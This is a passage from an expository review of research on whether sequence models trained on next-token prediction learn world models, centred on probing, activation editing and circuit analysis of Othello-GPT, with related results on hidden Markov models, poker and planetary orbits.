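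Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, make a similar separation in general terms. They define a system's state as its complete set of responses to a fixed collection of queries, and ask how well a representation that predicts some of the responses preserves all of them. Their bound on the error has one part that shrinks as records cover more of the possible observations, and another that depends on which queries the model has to predict. For example, if every query in training concerns an object's height, no number of records will determine its color. A continuation that distinguishes two boards is a query in this sense, and a record tests it only if the players play it.

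Low loss does guarantee something about longer stretches of play. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider any yes-or-no test of a history and the $k$ steps after it, such as whether all $k$ steps are legal. Let $\delta$ be the model's average loss per step above the minimum. The gap between how often real continuations pass the test and how often the model's own continuations do, averaged over histories from the data, is at most

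$$\sqrt{\frac{k\delta}{2}}$$

With $\delta = 0.0023$, the bound is 0.11 for 10 steps and 0.34 for 100. A test that detects the heuristic's mistakes would show a smaller gap, roughly 0.01 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 100.

The main theorem covers recurrent networks. If a small test could tell a model's output from the data, then a slightly larger model could build in the test and reach a lower loss. So if a model has the lowest loss for its size, and a slightly larger one would gain almost nothing, no such test can exist. A program that tracks the board and flags illegal moves is a test of this kind, so the theorem supports the idea that prediction leads to rule-following. But the theorem only concerns averages over histories from the training distribution, so a model can pass while failing badly on unusual histories. The guaranteed improvement is also tiny, since a test with a gap of 0.1 over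 10 steps implies only that the loss can fall by at least 0.00025 per step. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum loss.

A low prediction error doesn't always require a model to learn the underlying causes, even on simple tasks. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) studies a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central node. The model is given a list of the connections, the center and a goal, and has to write out the path to the goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because each later node has only one next node. Ordinary transformers learned to follow the connections but guessed the first step, so with two paths they reached the goal half the time. On a path of 20 nodes, that guess adds only about 0.035 nats to the average loss per node, so training does little to correct it. Hu and colleagues also prove that once a model follows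 the connections perfectly, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, which networks trained by gradient descent are notoriously bad at.

### What optimal prediction requires

Even an optimal predictor needs only a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future, and that summary can leave out some facts about what produced the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) study this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* using hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a token with each move. An ideal observer sees only the tokens, and its belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Two histories with the same belief state have the same distribution over all possible futures.

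Write the belief state as a row of probabilities $\eta$. For each token $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving to state $j$, starting from state $i$. After seeing $x$, the observer updates to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

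In one of their examples, a process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. After seeing 0 1, the observer is certain that the random bit comes next. After 1 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next token has an even chance of being 0 or 1, but the token after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the two histories as the same could still predict the next token as well as possible, but it would do worse on the one after. In general, any difference between two possible futures eventually affects some next-token prediction, so training on next tokens can teach a model about the distant future.

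Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and looked for a linear map from the activations to the belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered the same fractal from the final layer. When they shuffled which belief state went with which history, the pattern collapsed to a point.

Another process emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next token. The map worked only when it used the activations of all layers. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2$ of 0.95), but they matched distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2$ of 0.31). The network therefore represented differences between belief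 states even when those differences didn't affect the next-token prediction.

This is the best evidence for a link between prediction and hidden structure in cases where we can derive from theory exactly what to look for. But the processes had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use the belief states to make their predictions.

If chess or Othello players move at random, the board position determines the distribution of future moves, so the belief states are the board positions. With human players, their strength also helps to predict what comes next, so the belief state has to include something about the players as well as the board.

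A sufficient summary need not include any causes. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many different hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and nothing in the data favors one of them over another. The sequence of a 0, a 1 and a random bit might come from one clerk working through a list of three instructions, or from three clerks taking turns. "The random bit is next" is a sufficient summary in both cases, but we can't tell from it whether there is a second clerk, or what would happen if someone sent that clerk home. In the theory behind this work, minimal summaries are called "causal states", but they are defined entirely by what they predict.

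A transformer also doesn't have to hold the summary in one place. Hu and colleagues prove this with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so after the first letter the network's final layer can be in the same state whether it has read A or B. The network predicts the third letter by attending to the first. Its loss is one bit for the first letter and zero afterwards, which is optimal, yet the final layer's state after one letter doesn't determine the rest of the sequence. A recurrent network couldn't do this, because it carries forward only its current state. The result is compatible with that of Shai and colleagues, who had to combine several layers to recover the belief states of the three-bit process.

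Looking back in this way gives a model no particular reason to treat two routes to the same place alike, which is what compression measures. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a training target to correct this. A small extra network has to predict the transformer's next final-layer state from its current one and the next token. If the predictions of both tokens and states are exact, they prove, then each final-layer state is a belief state, because one can read off the next token's probabilities, choose a token, update the state and repeat. They compared several kinds of training on random routes through Manhattan:

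| Training target | Legal next turn | Compression | Effective dimensions | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several tokens ahead | 100% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Next token and next state | 100% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |
| True street map | 100% | 1.00 | – | 100% |

The number of effective dimensions is roughly the number of independent directions the final-layer states use. To test detours, the experimenters replaced 75% of each model's chosen turns with random legal ones. The models all score the same on legal next turns. Training on the new target made the states much more compact, but compression improved only from 0.65 to 0.71. A model trained to predict several tokens ahead handled detours equally well without any guarantee of belief states, so the theorem can't fully explain the better routes.

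### What records of legal play can teach

Records of legal play contain no illegal play, which limits what anyone can infer from them. In 1967 Mark Gold proved that no method can identify every language in even some quite simple families from examples alone. A language here is any set of strings, such as all legal chess games. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give a proof that uses integers instead of strings. Suppose the hidden set is either all the integers or all the integers from some number up. An opponent lists its members, and after each one the learner names a set.

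The opponent lists 0 and −1, then 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this continued forever, the set would be all integers from −1 up, so a successful learner must name that set at some point. When it does, the opponent lists −2 and continues upward until the learner names all integers from −2 up, then lists −3, and so on. The opponent eventually lists every integer, so the right answer is the set of all integers, but the learner keeps naming wrong sets and never settles.

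Producing valid new examples is much easier than identifying the set they come from. If the hidden set consists of evenly spaced numbers with no upper end, and the learner has seen 4 and 10, then 16, 22 and 28 must belong to it whatever the spacing is. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, some algorithm eventually produces only valid new strings without having to identify the language. By the same reasoning, a model could in principle play legal chess forever without having identified the rules. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the definition of successful generation lets a generator leave out valid strings, so the model might also use only a narrow range of legal play.

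Balogh and Jelasity conclude that a chess model trained on samples can at best be sound, and can't also allow every legal game. That conclusion seems too strong for real networks. The opponent in Gold's setting can withhold an informative example for any length of time, but training records have frequencies, and the log loss depends on them. A model that reserves 1% of its probability for moves that never occur has an extra loss of 0.01 nats on every move, so a move's absence from the records is evidence against it.

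A network of fixed size and numerical precision can also represent only finitely many languages, and a learner can eventually identify the right one in any finite collection, but there is no fixed limit on how many examples this takes. If one candidate language contains all strings and the other contains only strings of even length, an opponent who chooses the examples can show even-length strings for as long as he likes before showing an odd one. A rule that matters once in a million games causes much the same difficulty, even without an opponent.

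Computation also limits what a model can learn. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) considers a learner that gets far more help than a game record offers. At every point in each example, a teacher lists all the next symbols that could still lead to a valid string. This makes some rules much easier to learn. For example, if valid strings need a 1 in second place and a 0 in fourth, one example with these lists reveals the whole rule.

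For finite automata in general, the labels may be almost useless. One can add a bit to the end of the strings of a hard-to-learn automaton, so that a final 1 is always valid and a final 0 is valid only if the original automaton accepts everything before it. Both symbols are always possible before that last bit, so the earlier labels contain no information. The last label only shows whether the original automaton accepts the string, so the new automaton is still hard to learn. An efficient method for learning every such automaton could break standard cryptographic systems such as RSA. If those systems are secure, no such method exists, with or without neural networks.

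This result concerns the hardest automata, whose state stays hidden until the last moment, much as it does in the stacking game. In chess and Othello, nearly every move immediately changes which moves are legal, so the records contain far more information about the board.

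## Board positions found inside models trained only on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the center, two of each color, and black moves first. A new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight, unbroken line between itself and another disc of the mover's color. The mover then flips the trapped discs to their own color. A player with no such move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

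Suppose black starts on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. If black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 is between two black discs and turns black. White then has three legal moves: C4, C6 and E6. A predictor that tracked where discs were placed but not when they flipped would still have D5 as white. It would predict the illegal moves B5, D3 and F5 along with C4 and E6, and it would miss C6. After the moves C5, C4, E3 and C6, the disc that black placed on C5 is white, but the list of moves doesn't record that change.

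### Training on random games

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. The model is a transformer with 8 layers and 512 numbers for each move in the sequence. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so the model starts with no information that C4 is next to C5.

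When moves are chosen at random, predicting them depends unusually closely on the rules. If $n$ moves are legal, each comes next with probability $1/n$. The lowest possible loss on that move is $\ln n$, and a model reaches it only by spreading its probability evenly over exactly the legal moves. For white's first reply in the example, that is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Human players favor some legal moves over others, but with random players a model only has to learn which moves are legal. A model with the lowest loss therefore makes exact next-step predictions, which are enough to capture the rules by the theorem of Vafa and colleagues.

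The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. To test for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree. The new model's top predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time. Some positions that follow C5 also arise from other openings, but the model receives only moves, and its training games included no sequence that began with C5.

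A model can pass this test by identifying just one legal move in each position. Sampling moves from its probabilities is a harder test, because if it gives any probability to illegal moves, it will eventually play one. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 full games this way, and 885 contained no illegal moves. This is roughly one illegal move in 500, about twenty times the rate for top predictions. The model nearly always plays legally, but it doesn't meet the exact condition in the theorem.

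### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes did badly. Their error never fell below 20.4%, and on an untrained network it was already between 27% and 29%. They then tried a probe with one hidden layer,

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The error of this probe was 11.3% after the first layer and fell to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. On the untrained network it stayed at about 26%.

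A nonlinear probe, like the elaborate decoder in the experiment with simple stories, might itself be computing the board from information about the moves. The comparison with the untrained network is some evidence against this, because that network's activations also carry information about the moves, and the same kind of probe recovered little from them. But training might have organized that information better without producing a board.

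### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, Li and colleagues edited its activations as follows:

1. They gave the model part of a game and chose one square to change, for example turning a white disc on E6 black.
2. They ran the model as far as the fourth layer and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe read the altered board. Each adjustment was a small step that lowered the probe's loss: $x \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')/\partial x$. Here $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's log loss for that board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.
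3. They let the next layer compute its output from the adjusted activations, adjusted that output in the same way, and continued to the last layer.
4. They counted the moves legal on the altered board, took the same number of the model's top predictions, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

Repeating the edit matters because later layers also use information that a single edit doesn't change. In one case, an edit at the fifth layer changed a disc's color, and the next layer changed it back. After further edits, the layers stopped undoing the change.

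On 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the edited model made an average of 0.12 errors in predicting which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

The unreachable positions are the stronger test because no sequence of moves leads to them, so a table matching histories to replies would have no entry for them. The network must compute legal moves from the state of individual squares, using a procedure that works on boards unlike any in its training. This is evidence that the network learned the rule for which moves are legal on a given board, but not that it learned the rule for turning discs over, because the edit sets a disc's color directly and bypasses whatever the network does to update it.

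To find out which squares a prediction depends on, Li and colleagues also changed the model's representation of each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects were nearly always the ones that made the move legal.

### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labeled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model but labeled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with at most 75% when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty".

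A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's color, with black as $+1$, is then

$$c = m \times s$$

Suppose the network stores $m$ along some direction in its activations. A large value along that direction means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. A linear probe for color has to use the same weights on every turn, so the two cases cancel. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ with the player to move, $s$, as the earlier nonlinear probes probably did.

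The relative labels also suit the task better. The model predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the mover, so the same computations can serve both colors. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human categories onto a network. It also means that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

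The linear directions allow a much simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the mover's by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer, with no repeated optimization. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Such a simple edit gives less reason to suspect that the editing procedure, rather than the model, is producing the right answers.

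The researchers also found a direction that represents whether the latest move flipped a disc. Subtracting it for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This result bears on the rule for updating the board, which the earlier edits had bypassed. However, it shows only that the network represents the flip and uses it.

The board does not explain all of the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. The board they decoded from the model also became less accurate toward the end of the game. Most squares are full by then and many of the empty ones are legal, so a cruder method may work nearly as well. But when they edited the board in positions from the second half of the game, the errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the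 model has more than one way of finding legal moves, and that it still uses the board in one of them.

### How much of the board the moves give away

An untrained network is an easy baseline to beat. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how much of the board one can predict from simple facts about the moves, without flipping any discs, and then retested the published model's activations against that figure.

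| What the predictor receives | Accuracy on black, white or empty |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always the commonest answer) | 46% |
| The square and the move number | 62% |
| Also, what happened in the last few moves | 66% |
| Also, who placed a disc on the square and when | 80% |
| Activations, linear probe | 74% |
| Activations, nonlinear probe | 89% |

The fourth row is the best score Garg obtained without any flips. The linear probe falls below it, so its 74% gives no sign that the network has worked out the effect of a single flip. For the other probes, Garg calculates the share of the remaining distance that the probe covers:

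$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the best score from simple facts, and the ceiling is 100% because the moves fully determine the board. When squares are labeled mine, yours or empty, the floor is 81% and the linear probe scores 98.6%, so it covers 0.92 of the gap between floor and ceiling. The nonlinear probe for black and white covers only 0.45 of its gap.

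That last number makes the original result look weaker than it should. Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions and describes the scores as lower bounds. The nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues was 98.3% accurate, which would cover about nine tenths of the gap between the same floor and perfect accuracy. The floor could also be higher, since a predictor with a few rough rules about flips would presumably beat 80%, as Garg acknowledges. A higher floor would lower every share in the comparison. Still, the linear probe for mine and yours gets fewer than 2% of squares wrong, while the best predictor without flips gets 19% wrong, so the network's activations clearly contain much more than a record of where discs were placed.

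### Other networks and other rules

Most of this evidence comes from one trained network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello and varied the number of random games. The table gives the range of error rates across the seven models when they had no prior training on language.

| Training games | Illegal top predictions, one move | Error rate, two moves in a row |
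|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36–74% | 71–88% |
| 20,000 | 24–38% | 63–77% |
| 200,000 | 14–21% | 44–49% |
| 2 million | 8–16% | 26–36% |
| Nearly 24 million | under 0.1% | 3–6% |

More than one architecture can therefore learn to predict legal moves almost perfectly, but only after training on a great many games. After two million games, the models' top prediction was still illegal about one time in ten. Pretraining on language often made the results worse.

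Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a network's information fits together. They compared the networks directly by finding a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After this alignment, the similarity between models trained on random games ranged from 73% to 97%, which they regard as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems doubtful, because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and a quarter to slightly over a third of their top predictions were illegal. The models therefore did not share an accurate board, though they might have shared something simpler, such as a record of which squares were full.

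Changing the rules is a better test, because a network that has learned how the board changes should end up with a different board under different rules. Chawla and colleagues designed three variants. In one, a move turns over only the outermost two of the trapped discs. Another starts from a more spread-out position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs from the board. The third is ordinary Othello with scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square now stands for another. They trained 8-layer transformers on single games and on equal mixtures of two, and scored their predictions by

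$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D(P \,\|\, Q)}{D(P \,\|\, U)}$$

where $D$ is the divergence from the earlier discussion of log loss, $P$ gives the true probabilities of the next move, $Q$ the model's, and $U$ the same probability to every move. A perfect model scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Every model scored above 0.98. This is a stricter test than checking the top prediction, because the model must also give each of the other legal moves about the right probability.

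Linear probes could read the board in all the games. The same moves often leave a square one color in ordinary Othello and another in the first variant, so a record of placements could not produce both boards. In a model trained on two games, editing with a probe direction learned from one game changed the predictions for the other nearly as effectively as using a direction learned from that other game.

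With scrambled tokens, the directions for the two versions of the game at first looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions). A single rotation of one set onto the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same procedure. When Chawla and colleagues then fed the model an ordinary game and rotated its activations at any layer but the last, it predicted the corresponding moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly. The network had apparently learned one representation of the board and connected it to two sets of labels.

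The variant in which trapped discs disappear shows how much this representation depends on the training data. Some move sequences are legal in both that variant and ordinary Othello, but random games of the variant rarely stay legal in both for long. Out of 20 million such games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to remain legal in both at move 5, 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. To predict well on a longer sequence of this kind, a model must treat it as ordinary Othello. On such sequences, probes at the fifth layer read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%.

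The network could represent the variant's board very well in typical games of the variant, but this representation degraded where it almost never helped to predict the next move. This fits the earlier calculation of the penalty for a rare mistake. Chawla and colleagues partly restored the representation by pushing the activations toward the variant at an early layer, which raised the accuracy from 67% to 77%.

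### Whether the network registers a broken rule

Representing the state of each square is different from detecting that a move has broken a rule. Cao and colleagues divide illegal moves into three groups: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. They took positions from random games, replaced the move played with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations after the fifth layer.

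One probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another classified moves as legal or as one of three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on moves onto occupied squares, which is odd because that rule is the easiest to check from the list of moves.

Othello-GPT's training data contained no illegal moves, so its activations might differ after one simply because the history is unfamiliar. The second probe suggests this is not the full explanation, since unfamiliarity alone would not reveal which rule a move had broken. Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without training a probe on labeled examples, by measuring how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. The distance tended to be shorter than usual around an illegal move. A score based on this distance ranked an illegal move above a legal one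 about 68% of the time. This rose to 75% when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few learned features. They make no causal claim, and the experiment does not show that the model uses this information to keep its own moves legal.

### When the record does not determine the state

Poker is a harder case than Othello because each player has cards that the others can't see. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-type model on more than two million computer-generated hands of Texas Hold'em, in which players combine private cards with shared ones. The training differed slightly from ordinary next-step prediction because the model had to fill in tokens removed from the record.

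A nonlinear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, from the poker model's activations about 98% of the time, compared with about 80% for a linear probe. But the rank follows directly from the player's cards and the shared cards, and the probe worked best in the earliest layers, so it may well have computed the rank itself from information about the cards. A baseline like the one Garg used for Othello would be particularly useful here.

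The more relevant result concerns a player's chance of winning, which depends on cards the record doesn't show. Kamel and colleagues hid every private card except one player's and trained a probe to estimate that player's chance. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the values from simulation, so they explained about a third of the variation. An ideal predictor of poker would need to track probabilities over the hidden cards, much as the small networks of Shai and colleagues tracked probabilities over hidden states. A correlation of 0.59 is compatible with that, but also with a rough estimate of how strong the player's own cards are, such as rating aces highly. Kamel and colleagues did not edit the activations, so it is unknown whether the model uses the information. The evidence for hidden states in games is therefore much weaker than the evidence for visible ones.

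### What a board inside a network licenses

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, offers a way to avoid overclaiming from the Othello results. In Wu's example, two systems have the same map of six places and search it for routes in the same way. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. Both then receive complete reports about which places are connected in a different network. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using the old one. No number of questions about the first map would have revealed this difference, because a system can make full use of a map without being able to make one.

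Wu argues that the activation edits to Othello-GPT are evidence that the trained network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, including on boards it had not encountered. They do not establish that the network could work out the rules of another game from examples, or choose informative moves to test a guess. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello work as support for the view that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. According to Wu, that view is right if it refers to the network's demonstrated use of a board representation, but it needs further evidence if it means an ability to learn new worlds.

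The variants of Chawla and colleagues do not change this. Their mixed models can identify which of two games a sequence comes from, but they were trained on millions of examples of both. Training produced each model's representation of the board, and the claim about prediction concerns training. Training on next moves alone, with enough random games, led several networks to represent the state of the Othello board and use it, rather than learn a lookup table or a list of placements, either of which would have been a poor substitute.

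The training conditions, however, were close to ideal. Each legal move was equally likely to appear, so the records covered all the rules very evenly. Random moves also meet Kori and Russo's conditions for a prediction from records to hold under intervention. People who play to win avoid most legal moves, and the records omit their reasons for choosing the others. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of Othello-GPT on championship games, and it predicted illegal moves far more often. That dataset was much smaller, though, so the cause is hard to identify.

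The random games show that a network can learn the state of a game from legal moves. They don't test whether it can learn how experts think, because random moves reflect no plan, preference or habit for a model to discover.

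## Rules of thumb that predict well without a single underlying law

A probe can read the board from inside Othello-GPT, but it would read the same board however the network computes it. The network might use one short procedure, as a programmer would, that starts at the new disc, looks along each of the eight directions, and flips the discs that the new disc traps. Or it might use many narrow rules, each about a few particular squares and each right most of the time, which together nearly always give the correct board.

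### One rule worked on a board

In 2024 a small research project tried to find out which of these the network does. The researchers looked for squares whose decoded contents changed from one layer to the next, then traced the change back to the parts of the network that caused it. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from the project, begins with a game in which a player has just moved to A4. After the first layer, a probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "yours". After the second, it correctly reads "yours". (The network is now predicting the other player's move, so "yours" means a disc of the player who has just moved.)

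Each layer contains 2,048 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations and, when the sum is high enough, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to them. One neuron in the second layer accounted for about 37% of the change at C4, and about 60% of its activity came from the signal that someone had just played A4. The A4 signal, acting through this neuron, therefore explains 20–25% of the change. The neuron's behavior over 50 games fits a simple rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, it shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours".

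Suppose black moves to A4, with white discs on B4 and C4 and a black disc on D4. B4 and C4 turn black and D4 is already black, so all three are "yours" from white's point of view, and the rule is right. Now suppose B4 is black and C4 is white, and A4 is legal only because of a line in another direction. C4 stays white, but the rule still pushes the prediction for C4 toward black because it doesn't take the discs' colors into account.

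The neuron fired in 44 of the 50 games, all except the six in which B4 or C4 was still empty. (A first-layer neuron detects when B4 is empty and suppresses this one.) In seven of the 44 games, the neuron fired even though B4 or C4 was "mine". Later layers corrected the mistake every time, by the fifth layer at the latest.

### The evidence for many such rules

One rule is weak evidence about a whole network, and the case study presents the wider claim only as a conjecture. The rest of the project found more evidence for it. The rule about A4 doesn't carry over to equivalent lines elsewhere on the board, as a general flipping procedure would. In many games the decoded contents of a square change back and forth from layer to layer, as you would expect if the network is adding up rules that are often right and sometimes wrong. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because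 nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

The researchers also studied how the network computes the legal moves from the board. A move to a corner can trap a line of one to six discs in any of three directions, so 18 patterns make that move legal. The whole board has 1,036 such patterns. The researchers treated each neuron as a detector for patterns that make one move legal and tested it on 60,000 positions. They scored the detectors by F1, which is 1 only for a detector with no misses and no false alarms.

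The researchers found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99. In three of the later layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% under looser criteria. The true coverage is probably a little higher, because the total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for the four center squares, which are never empty. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves.

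Their best guess was that the network relies on a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm. "Heuristics" seems to me to describe the half of the computation that includes the rule about A4 better than the half that includes the 1,036 patterns. The rule about A4 is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, because it was wrong in seven of the 44 games in which it applied. The full set of patterns is the rule for legal moves, written out square by square, and is never wrong.

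### What eight layers can do

Readers of the project's report asked whether a tidier solution was possible. The programmer's procedure updates the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row, because the discs that a move flips depend on earlier flips. The network has only eight layers, too few to do this one move at a time. It also can't always continue from a board it has already finished. If it completes the board for move 20 in the sixth layer, the sixth layer at move 21 can't use that board, because it can read only what the first five layers computed at move 20. This architecture may not be able to do much better than make rough guesses that later layers correct.

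Another reader compared the network to a program that checks legal moves with a few nested loops. If hardware ran all the checks at once, someone examining it would find hundreds of apparently unrelated local tests and no loop. Theorists who study parallel circuits face the same problem, because each circuit accepts inputs of only one size. They treat a family of circuits as one algorithm if a single program can generate the circuit for every size. A short program could easily list the 1,036 patterns, and those for a larger board. It is much less clear that a short program could generate the rules for updating the board, because the rule about A4 has no counterpart on similar lines.

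Later evidence is more mixed. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such neurons by fitting a small decision tree to each one. Each tree uses up to four yes-or-no questions about the position to predict how strongly the neuron fires. In one later layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons entirely.

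Switching off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 1.5% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe. But in about 70% of the positions with the pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

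Maar (2025), in *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, tested rules for flipping discs, such as "two of my discs lie in this direction before one of yours", and found mild evidence against neatly interpretable neurons. According to Singh and colleagues, Maar also identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't consist of local rules. The model's representation of the board also seems less piecemeal. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the directions for different squares and colors share structure that a separate probe for each square can't reveal. Local rules may still play a large role, but calling them independent now looks too strong.

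### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary motion is a cleaner test, because a single short law covers every case. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each record lists the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. The model learned to predict the next position very accurately. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

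Kepler could predict orbits well too, by treating them as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses, and it also applies to problems other than predicting orbits:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. To test whether the model had learned anything like this formula, the researchers fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further, to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

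They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

For comparison, they predicted forces with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

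Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The formulas alone are weak evidence for that, because fitting a formula to badly wrong predictions will probably give a different and strange result each time. The formulas do show that the fine-tuned model wasn't applying Newton's law.

Another objection is that no predictor could learn a small planet's mass from its orbit, because a heavier planet feels a proportionally larger force and so moves in the same way. The researchers partly accounted for this. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from each system they tested. They also repeated the experiments with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the results were just as bad.

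### The inductive bias probe

The force experiment tests one quantity. Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of whether a model relies on a given state, such as a board position, when it learns something new. They call it an inductive bias probe, although it examines how a model generalizes and doesn't read its activations. For Othello it works like this:

1. Collect many sequences of moves, including different orders of moves that lead to the same board.
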